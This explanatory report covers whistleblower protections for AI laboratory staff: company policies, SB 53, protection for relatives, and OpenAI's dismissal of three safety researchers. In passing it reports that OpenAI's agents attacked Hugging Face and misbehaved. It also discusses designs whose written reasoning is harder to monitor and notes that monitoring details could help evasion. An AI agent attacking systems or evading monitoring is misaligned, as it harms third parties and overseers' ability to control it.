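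OpenAI denies any link with safety concerns. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. It also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. No court has examined either account, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether the company followed its own rules.

A company could make its promise not to retaliate more binding by writing it into employment contracts. It could also include the promise in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. If a large developer then retaliated, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken its own framework, a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The employee would still have to bring her own claim for compensation.

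### What the other laboratories disclose

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It distinguishes three levels of openness: acknowledging that a policy exists, publishing it, and publishing evidence of how well it works. The table in AIWI's *AI Companies* shows that all six companies acknowledge having a policy, only OpenAI has published one, and none has published evidence of how well its policy works. The table is out of date on Anthropic, which AIWI credited in December 2025 with partial publication.

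The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, usually with a threat of legal action. The article does not name the company.

AIWI argues that companies can publish their reporting procedures without harm to themselves, because the procedures contain no trade secrets, and that firms such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML already do so. Before Anthropic published its policy, one of its employees replied to similar requests that a written policy matters little compared with whether the company follows it, and that preparing internal documents for release takes time. Both points are fair, but a published policy lets job applicants and lawyers see what the company has left out. For example, outsiders can see that OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines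 for safety concerns only because the company published it.

AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The timing weakens that claim a little, because Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Act didn't require companies to publish their policies, but it did require an anonymous reporting channel.

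The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them about their whistleblowing policies in 2025. According to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the questions included whether the people handling reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, and whether the policy covered credible safety concerns about conduct that might break no specific rule. The marks below come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), in which 10 is the highest mark shown.

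| | Overall | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information on reporting outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The institute gave these marks in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The gap between Google and Anthropic is too small to mean much. Some of the evidence came from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes, for example, that Anthropic supplied details of its confidentiality and anti-retaliation terms in its survey response. Still, the marks suggest that Meta and xAI trail the other three by a wide margin.

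Google scored highly for coverage and outside reporting, but Google DeepMind had a lifetime non-disparagement clause with no exemption for protected disclosures. Contracts can be more restrictive than a company's policy, so employees have to read both. AIWI also cites a comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google's whistleblowing system ranked among the bottom three. That study covered Google as a whole, so it is weak evidence about Google DeepMind's London laboratory.

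Google and Meta are listed in the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to let employees report accounting problems anonymously. That duty doesn't cover reports about dangerous models. The institute gave Meta a mark of 8 for how easily the people covered by its policy can find it. AIWI lists the same policy as unpublished because AIWI wants enough detail for the public to judge the whole system.

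xAI told the institute in July 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). That is a weak reason, since other companies' policies also mainly concern their own staff. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists xAI among the companies bound by the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. One of the chapter's examples of good practice is to tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year, so xAI's staff at least should know what the policy contains.

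Mistral has published little about its internal reporting channels, but its staff are covered by more law than staff at most AI companies. Because Mistral is based in Paris and has well over 50 workers, it must meet the EU directive's deadlines for acknowledging and giving feedback on a report that it has breached the AI Act. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for responding to a comparable safety concern from an engineer in California.

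### Nobody publishes results

None of the six companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic has come closest. It informally gave METR some information on how staff had used its channel, and its policy commits it to monitoring and to internal and external reviews. AIWI has urged Anthropic to publish such information regularly.

The best evidence on whether staff trust the channels comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders at several laboratories. A large share did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity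 may be unusually distrustful, so these answers show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Figures from other industries suggest caution about internal channels. AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, and that internal reporters made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. Because these figures describe different groups, they give only a rough comparison. Combining them would make people who reported internally first about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be much smaller. Part of the difference may also arise because employers often don't know who has written to a regulator. An engineer concerned about fraud at a private laboratory has a second reason not to rely on an internal report alone, because Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

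Without figures from the laboratories, outsiders cannot tell what an absence of reported concerns means. If a laboratory with 3,000 staff receives two safety reports in a year, its managers may be resolving concerns in ordinary meetings, or its engineers may be afraid to use the hotline. A high number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US listed companies, which found that firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines. The study doesn't prove that a hotline prevents misconduct, because better-run firms may attract more reports.

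The most useful figures would be how many safety reports changed a decision, how long they took to handle, and how many of the people who made them left within a year. A company with few reports could publish ranges or combine several years to reduce the risk of identifying someone. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published some whistleblowing statistics.

SB 53 will fill only a small part of the gap. The California Attorney General's annual figures, due from January 2027, will cover the reports he has reviewed himself. Directors of large frontier developers should already be receiving the internal reports every quarter, but the Act doesn't require them to disclose the contents to anyone else.

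## Are relatives protected when they work in the same industry?

Third-party retaliation means punishing someone connected with the whistleblower, such as her husband, her sister or a close colleague. A laboratory may be able to do this through that person's job. The Institute for Law & AI points out that in the San Francisco Bay Area, both spouses often work in the AI industry.

The risk of retaliation against a relative can deter an engineer who has accepted the risk to her own job, because her husband never agreed to risk his. If they work at the same laboratory, they could lose both incomes at once. At the median pay Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers, they would lose about $1.1 million a year, roughly half of it in one company's equity. This is so far only a legal risk, since the institute gives no example of an AI company retaliating in this way.

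### The fired fiancé

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. North American Stainless, LP* (2011). Eric Thompson and his fiancée, Miriam Regalado, both worked for the company. In February 2003 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, told the company that Regalado had filed a sex discrimination charge. Three weeks later the company fired Thompson. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. An appeals court rejected his claim by 10 votes to 6 because he had not done anything the statute protects.

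The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. At that stage of the case, the Court had to assume that the company fired Thompson to punish Regalado, so it never decided whether this was true. It considered whether such a firing would be unlawful and, if so, whether Thompson could sue.

Title VII forbids any action by an employer that might well dissuade a reasonable worker from making a charge of discrimination, and the justices thought it obvious that a worker might stay silent if she knew her fiancé would be fired. The company objected that it would be hard to draw a line between a fiancé and a girlfriend, close friend or trusted co-worker, so an employer would risk a lawsuit whenever it fired anyone connected to someone who had complained. The Court acknowledged the force of this objection but declined to list the relationships that count. It expected that firing a close family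 member would almost always be unlawful, and that a milder reprisal against an acquaintance would almost never be.

The second question, whether Thompson himself could sue, was harder. Title VII allows a "person claiming to be aggrieved" to sue. The Court settled on a "zone of interests" test, under which a person can sue if the interest he wants to defend is arguably one that the statute protects. This test is narrower than allowing anyone who suffered a loss to sue, which would include a shareholder whose shares fell because the company fired a valuable employee for racist reasons. It is broader than allowing only the person who had complained to sue, which would have excluded Thompson. Thompson passed the test because he was an employee and Title VII exists to protect employees from their employers, and because the company had hurt him in order to hurt Regalado.

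### Why *Thompson* may not help an AI engineer

The ruling interprets Title VII, so it directly helps only the relatives of people who complain about discrimination. Courts can apply the same reasoning to other laws. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in a separate opinion that appeals courts had already accepted a similar rule under the National Labor Relations Act. But the Court relied heavily on Title VII's wording, especially its ban on retaliation, which is not limited to changes in the terms of employment.

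The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Grassley introduced it in the US Senate, does not mention relatives. It bars an employer from discriminating against a "covered individual" in the terms and conditions of that individual's work because of a lawful act "done by the covered individual". Suppose a married couple work at the same company, and it fires the husband because his wife reported a problem. He has done no such act himself, and his dismissal does not change the terms of her job. She could argue that the company was harassing her or discriminating against her "indirectly", both of which the bill forbids. The company would reply that those words, too, apply only to the terms of her own employment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses similar language, so couples at a listed company face the same difficulty.

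### What California added in 2015

The California Senate Committee on Labor and Industrial Relations' *Bill Analysis* (2015) describes *Su v. Siemens*, in which a construction foreman made several safety complaints and the employer dismissed his son, who also worked there. The court ruled against the father and son, holding that state law did not protect the son. California's legislature later addressed this lack of protection.

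The legislature then added subdivision (h) to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of law. In FindLaw's copy of the text, an employer may not punish an employee for being a "family member" of someone who made a protected report, or who is merely "perceived" to have made one.

Because of the word "perceived," an engineer's husband still has a claim if a laboratory fires him after wrongly guessing that she wrote an anonymous report. The section does not define "family member," so a company could argue that an engaged couple like Thompson and Regalado are not yet family.

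It is also unclear whether both relatives must work for the same company. ECJ's *New Law Extends Retaliation Protections to Family*, a law firm's note, describes the change as protecting family members "who work for the same employer", and the committee wanted to address that situation. But the statute doesn't contain those words. Another subdivision forbids an employer to punish an employee for a report she made in a former job, so the section already covers some reports about other companies. A whistleblower's husband who was fired by a rival laboratory could rely on this, though no court is known to have decided the point in an AI case.

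If the engineer reports that her company broke SB 53, section 1102.5 protects the report, so subdivision (h) protects her husband. If she is a covered employee and reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, section 1107.1 protects her instead. According to FindLaw's text, that section preserves the rights in section 1102.5 but has no rule of its own for family members, so her husband probably has no claim.

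If a company fires a whistleblower's husband, she may have a claim herself. Section 1107.1 forbids the company to retaliate against her and doesn't limit retaliation to changes in her own job. A court could follow *Thompson* and treat her husband's dismissal as a way of punishing her. If she asked for a temporary order, the court would also have to consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The company would answer that the legislature wrote a rule for relatives in 2015 and left it out of SB 53 ten years later. That argument is a serious obstacle after *Su v. Siemens*.

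The Institute for Law & AI thinks that leaving relatives unprotected could strongly discourage whistleblowers and has no clear benefits. Employers would point to the objection raised in *Thompson*. It has more force at a laboratory with many couples, because managers might hesitate to dismiss a whistleblower's husband even for poor work. But he would still have to show that his wife's report contributed to the dismissal. In California, the Senate committee received no arguments against the 2015 bill, which suggests that a family rule need not be controversial.

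### Relatives under EU and British law

Article 4(4) of the EU's Whistleblower Directive extends its protection to third persons who are connected with the whistleblower and "could suffer retaliation in a work-related context". Colleagues and relatives are only examples, so an unmarried partner does not have to prove that he is family. The harm must be connected with work, so the directive would protect a brother who loses a promotion but not one whom a manager snubs socially.

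The directive's preamble describes a narrower group of relatives, those who also have a work-related connection with the whistleblower's employer, or with a customer or recipient of services. A preamble can guide a court, but it cannot override the article. The larger limit is that a relative's protection depends on the original report. If the engineer reports a danger that breaches no EU law, the directive protects neither her nor her husband, although national law may.

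Britain's Employment Rights Act protects the worker who made the disclosure but does not mention her relatives. A husband dismissed over his wife's report could bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, but unlike a whistleblower, he would need to have worked there long enough to qualify. His wife could argue that his dismissal also harmed her, but it is unclear how much of his lost salary a tribunal would award her.

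### One report and three employers

Suppose an engineer tells the authorities that her laboratory skipped a safety test it had promised to run. Her husband is a software engineer who had nothing to do with the report. He might lose out in three ways:

- he works at the same laboratory, which fires him;
- he applies for a job at a rival, which rejects him because of his wife's report;
- he works for a supplier of model testers, and the laboratory threatens to cancel its contract unless the supplier dismisses him.

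The table assumes that each law protects her own report. For Title VII, it assumes she complained about discrimination instead of a skipped test. For section 1107.1, it assumes she is a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

| Can he get protection? | The same laboratory fires him | A rival refuses to hire him | A supplier dismisses him under pressure |
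|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Yes, under *Thompson* | Doubtful | Uncertain, though his wife could probably sue the laboratory |
| California, section 1102.5(h) | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, against the supplier and perhaps the laboratory |
| California, section 1107.1 | Not expressly, though his wife might have a claim | No | Not expressly, though his wife might have a claim |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Not expressly, though his wife might have a claim | No | Not expressly, though his wife might have a claim |
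| EU directive | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| British whistleblower law | No | No | No |

A rival company that refuses to hire a whistleblower's relative is hard to hold liable under American law because it isn't trying to punish the whistleblower. The company in *Thompson* was using one employee to punish another, while the rival may only want to avoid hiring someone whose household includes a whistleblower. The wording of California's family rule is a further problem for job applicants, because the rule protects only an "employee", although the summary at the start of the act that added it, the California Legislature's *AB 1509* (2015), describes existing law as protecting any "employee or applicant for employment".

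EU law suits this case better because the directive defines retaliation by what prompted it, so it can cover a company other than the one the engineer reported. The directive also lists industry-wide blacklisting as a form of retaliation. But laboratories reject most applicants and seldom explain why, so the husband would struggle to prove retaliation under any law unless someone at the rival wrote down the real reason.

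The supplier case resembles a practice that supporters of California's 2015 act described to the Senate committee. Companies threatened to end a contract with a staffing agency if its workers used their rights, then used the agency to avoid responsibility when someone complained. The legislature responded by adding a "client employer" to the employers that section 1102.5 covers.

That term may not fit an AI supplier. *Non-Direct Hires*, a guide from California's chamber of commerce, defines a client employer as a business with at least 25 workers that obtains six or more of them from labour contractors for its usual business. Maechtlen and Howells, writing on California employment law, add that workers who are exempt under the state's rules for executives, administrators and professionals don't count. Many software engineers and researchers are exempt. A laboratory with 20 exempt testers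 and five hourly data labellers from suppliers would have only five workers who count, too few to make it a client employer.

The husband could still argue that the laboratory is responsible, because the statute says its list of employers is not exhaustive. He could also sue the supplier, his direct employer, if the court accepts that he and his wife need not work for the same company. His case is simpler under the EU directive, because his employer does business with hers, which gives him the work-related connection that the preamble describes.

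### What company policies offer relatives

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) does not mention relatives, but its wording could protect a couple who both work there. It defines retaliation as adverse action "against you" because you used the policy, or action "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns in good faith". "You" means anyone who provides services to OpenAI. If the company fired an engineer's husband to discourage her or her colleagues from raising concerns, that would fit the second part of the definition, even if he had reported nothing. If he worked for a rival, the policy would not apply to him because he would not be providing services to OpenAI.

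The policy's EU appendix goes further and, where EU law requires it, extends protection to "all categories of persons protected under Article 4" of the directive, which include relatives. The appendix lists many of those categories, from job applicants to companies connected with the whistleblower, but not relatives, so an employee in Dublin would have to look up the directive to learn that her husband is protected.

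AIWI's description of who can use Anthropic's December 2025 reporting policy doesn't mention relatives. Anthropic posted an update on 24 March 2026, so a couple should check the current wording before relying on it.

The best comparison between companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which asked whom each company's whistleblowing policy protects from retaliation. Companies could tick six groups:

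- current employees;
- former employees;
- contractors and self-employed workers;
- research collaborators and academic partners;
- people who assist whistleblowers;
- suppliers and vendors with access to company systems.

In the answers that the Future of Life Institute published, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all six options. OpenAI ticked current employees and contractors. xAI appears to have left the question blank, and the Chinese company Z.ai chose not to answer any of the whistleblowing questions.

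The survey did not list relatives among its six groups, so it cannot show whether a company excludes them. Companies could add comments at the end of the section, but the form did not prompt them to discuss families. Some relatives might qualify through one of the listed groups. A husband who helped his wife write her report could count as someone who assists a whistleblower, and one who works for a vendor might qualify as a supplier. A husband who knew nothing about the report and works for a rival would fit none of the groups.

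A company could close this gap by promising not to retaliate against anyone because of their connection to someone who raises a concern. The promise would need to cover pressure on suppliers as well as dismissals. It could not bind rival companies, which make their own hiring decisions.

### What an engineer can tell her husband

Even where a law protects a whistleblower's husband from retaliation, it does not permit her to share confidential information with him. None of these laws protects a report to him merely because he is her spouse. If he works for a rival, telling him about an unreleased model could be a serious breach of her NDA, even if she only wants advice. OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, with no exception for family. Even if he works at the same laboratory, he may not be allowed to see information that the company restricts to her team.

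Section 1102.5 would be little help if the company disciplined her for such a conversation, because it does not apply to actions employers take against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal trade secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not to a husband. Courts often recognise a privilege that lets spouses keep their private conversations out of evidence, but she would still owe her employer a duty of confidentiality.

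The conversation could also weaken a later retaliation claim. Suppose she reports a skipped test to the Attorney General and separately describes the secret results to her husband. If her employer fires her, it can say it did so because of what she told her husband. If he uses the information at work, her employer could sue him and perhaps his company.

She can warn her husband without taking that risk if she leaves out the model's name and what the tests found. She could say that she is worried about a problem at work, that she may report it, and that the report could affect both their jobs. He can keep dated notes of his managers' comments on his work, which may help him if the company claims it dismissed him for poor performance.

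## What happens when staff take a concern outside the company?

Whistleblower law seldom covers conversations with outside experts, so an employee who takes a safety concern to one usually needs her company's permission. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information, partly in their contacts with outsiders.

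### The researchers and their outside contacts

Korbak worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working out an answer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he became OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack from outside. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on OpenAI's own investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, notes that she had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development.

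That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted in *Hindustan Times*, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

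METR had meanwhile contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The dispute then developed quickly:

- **1 September:** The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak.
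- **Later in September:** OpenAI's security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and examined their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on.
- **1 October:** The *Journal* reported the dismissals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives this as the date of the dismissals too.
- **8 October:** The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
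- **9 October:** OpenAI publicly defended its decision.
- **29 October:** Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals.

### What each side says

Both sides agree that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR and that Wang had access to an executive's email, but they dispute nearly everything that would justify a dismissal.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
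| Confidential information | All three broke clear policies, more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" |
| The executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI gave Wang this as its reason, although she had asked IT to remove her access and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |
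| The real reason | Mishandled information, not safety concerns | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni believes it was putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests |

The researchers also deny leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being its source. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors.

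OpenAI replied in a statement in Financial Express that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has not published what information it accuses the three of mishandling. There can be good reasons to withhold this, since an explanation could reveal the secret or harm the people accused, but nobody outside the company can check the main allegation without it. Wang's case is especially hard to follow because OpenAI has said the access itself was not the problem but has not said what was.

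Balesni has suggested that the dismissals may not have been meant to punish a whistleblower. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If that is what happened, the dismissals were unfair but probably not unlawful, because an at-will employer may dismiss someone on a mistaken suspicion as long as the suspicion is its real reason.

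Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't recover them to prove a leak, and the researchers can't produce them to disprove one. The request to see personal phones may have been lawful. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking for personal messages, but it makes an exception for those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

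### Congress and the courts

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. He then led the letter of 29 October, which *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes. The signatories asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline for answers was 13 November.

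The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a political description that doesn't settle their legal status. Their letter could not compel OpenAI to answer, but a House committee could do so by subpoena once Democrats take control in January 2027.

As of early December 2026, none of the three is publicly known to have sued. They still have until around the start of April 2027 to file a charge with the labour board, and employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5.

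### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in the 2023 attempt to remove Altman. Some observers therefore suspected that office politics had contributed to the firings.

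Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had removed sensitive information from it first. He also described a memo he had sent to board members warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI told *The New York Times* the following month that his concerns had not led to his departure.

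If his account is right, the case shows why the standard of proof matters. Under the two-step test in SB 53, an employee in his position could win if the memo contributed to the dismissal, unless OpenAI proved that it would have fired him over the brainstorming document alone. But he would first have to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. A board member might count as a person with authority over him, and a warning that spies could steal a dangerous model might describe a catastrophic risk, but a general complaint about poor security would not be enough.

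Balesni's proposal raises a similar question because he discussed it with two audiences. His talks with a board member and an executive could be protected if he described a specific catastrophic danger, but an argument that the industry should avoid certain designs may be too general to qualify. OpenAI could also argue that it objected only to his separate talks with Greenblatt.

### Is a talk with a safety organisation a protected disclosure?

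California law probably does not protect employees who take a concern to an outside research organisation, even when the organisation knows more about the danger than any official, because neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 lists outside researchers as recipients.

An evaluator under contract to the company has the best claim to be an exception. METR, for example, had OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The law protects reports to people with authority to investigate, but both sections require that person to be an employee unless they have authority over the whistleblower. A lawyer could argue that a contractor investigating for the company should be treated as an employee, but no court is known to have accepted that argument in an AI case.

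The contract also helps because an employee who stays within its terms isn't breaching her confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI told Korbak to talk to METR, it would struggle to call those conversations misconduct in themselves. But permission to talk doesn't give an employee a right to keep the job. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. If that is true, it weakens OpenAI's stated reason but doesn't give him a claim. He would still need to show that the company punished him for a report to someone on the list.

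Section 1102.5 can also protect an employee who has not contacted a government agency. It forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes she "may disclose" information about a violation to one. If a manager writes that an engineer's talks with METR will end up with the Attorney General, and fires her to prevent that, she could have a claim. Without a message like that, she would find the motive very hard to prove.

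An employee's own lawyer is not on the lists either, so the company could argue that consulting the lawyer is not a protected disclosure. But the lawyer can report to the Attorney General on her behalf, and that report would be protected if it met the other conditions. Their conversation is also privileged, which normally keeps it out of court. A conversation with a lawyer employed by a safety organisation doesn't have the same privilege unless he agrees to act for her, because his client is the organisation.

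Taking a concern to a non-profit that has no contract with the company gives an employee neither permission to share confidential information nor legal protection if she does. She can discuss published research and describe a general worry, but sharing unreleased test results would probably breach her NDA.

| Whom she tells | Protected disclosure in California? | What can she share? |
|---|---|---|
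| An evaluator under contract | Probably not | Whatever the company allows |
| Her own lawyer | Not clearly, but the lawyer can make a protected report for her | What he needs to advise her. Federal immunity for trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law |
| A non-profit with no contract | No | Public or other non-confidential information |

A federal testing body would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so a covered employee could report a catastrophic danger directly to its experts.

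An evaluator's contract with an AI company can also make it risky for employees to confide in the evaluator. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, reports that Apollo's terms require assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not pre-approved. An engineer who asked to speak in confidence would therefore be revealed to the company. OpenAI says assessors can request talks with other employees. SB 53 probably doesn't forbid the restriction, since it bans only contracts that block reports to the recipients it lists.

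### Why companies want secrecy

A company can put strong technical controls on its model weights, which are very large files, but it has far less control over ideas. An engineer can explain the main points of a new model design in a few text messages, and a rival who understands them may save months of work. If the messages then delete themselves, the company can't find out what she said. It is therefore reasonable for the company to require even trusted staff to use approved channels.

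Trade secret law also gives laboratories a reason to restrict what staff disclose. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A laboratory that let researchers decide what to tell outsiders could weaken its case against someone who stole a design.

Staff also move between competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI accused Apple of obtaining confidential hardware plans by rehiring someone who had worked at OpenAI for six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple had already sued OpenAI in July over a similar allegation, which OpenAI denies. Outside safety researchers also change jobs (Greenblatt has since joined METR), and one group may work with several laboratories at once.

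Secrecy can also serve safety. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. After the Astra story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but said publicly that he worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. If a leak convinces competitors that a less transparent design works better, they may copy it. The researchers fear this too, so they also have a reason to want the details kept private.

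Espionage makes this more urgent. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked for OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September, staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

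Prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, not with espionage. They later alleged that he had communicated with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*.

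The case supports strict security, but it is weak evidence against whistleblower protection, because no proposal discussed for AI staff would protect someone who bugs a meeting room. The device also can't explain why OpenAI began questioning the three researchers, since OpenAI found it only after the leak investigation had started. The discovery may have made managers less willing to give anyone the benefit of the doubt.

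### Why outside experts are still needed

An official can more easily check whether a company filed a required report than whether a model's written reasoning still reflects how it reaches decisions. Even an expert inside one laboratory may not know whether a strange result is normal elsewhere. Outsiders can help, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ reports that METR and Redwood helped clarify the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, although both organizations called their investigation brief.

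Outside advice can help both the employee and the company. If an independent expert tells an engineer that her result is a measurement error, she may drop a report that would have wasted everyone's time. If the expert agrees with her, she will find it easier to show that her belief was reasonable.

Anthropic has tried to reconcile this with secrecy by giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It tells employees to share information with them, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. A written rule like this would have spared Korbak, who has asked companies to set clear rules on talking to auditors, some uncertainty. But the exception covers the subject that worried Balesni, so an Anthropic employee with his concern would still need special permission to raise it with METR.

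OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts what the assessors can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect the company against rumours, but they also give an employee little reason to expect that her account alone will reach the public.

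The Hans India reports that Wang worries frightened staff will not be frank with the auditors. Outsiders cannot easily measure how frank staff are, and Wang has an obvious interest in the dispute, but auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look.

### Asking a lawyer first

A private lawyer is usually the safest outsider to approach. He can work out whether an engineer is a covered employee, which authority should receive her report, and how much technical detail it needs. He can also contact an authority without naming her at first. The company's lawyers can't do this because they represent the company.

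Few employment lawyers can evaluate a training run, so a lawyer may hire an expert. Privilege can extend to that expert, but the federal trade secret immunity mentions only officials and lawyers. It is therefore safer to give the expert a description that contains no trade secrets. It is also safer for the employee to let the lawyer decide which documents are needed before copying any.

### AIWI's Third Opinion service

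AIWI offers a free service called Third Opinion for insiders who don't yet know whether their concern is serious. An employee contacts AIWI anonymously and explains what she wants to know without giving confidential information. AIWI helps her phrase the question, finds independent experts and passes their answers to her.

How much an employee reveals to an outside expert depends on how they word the question. Asking "How worrying is it if a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to its actions after training?" reveals almost nothing, because researchers discuss the problem openly. Adding the name of an unreleased model, its design and the size of the drop could expose a trade secret and perhaps the employee's identity. But an expert who sees only the general question may have to answer that it depends on the details.

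California law does not protect disclosures to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), and questions sent to its Third Opinion service are not covered by attorney-client privilege. An employee who uses the service therefore relies on staying anonymous and leaving out confidential information. If the answer confirms her concern, she still has to report it to a manager or a government authority to gain legal protection.

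### Acting together

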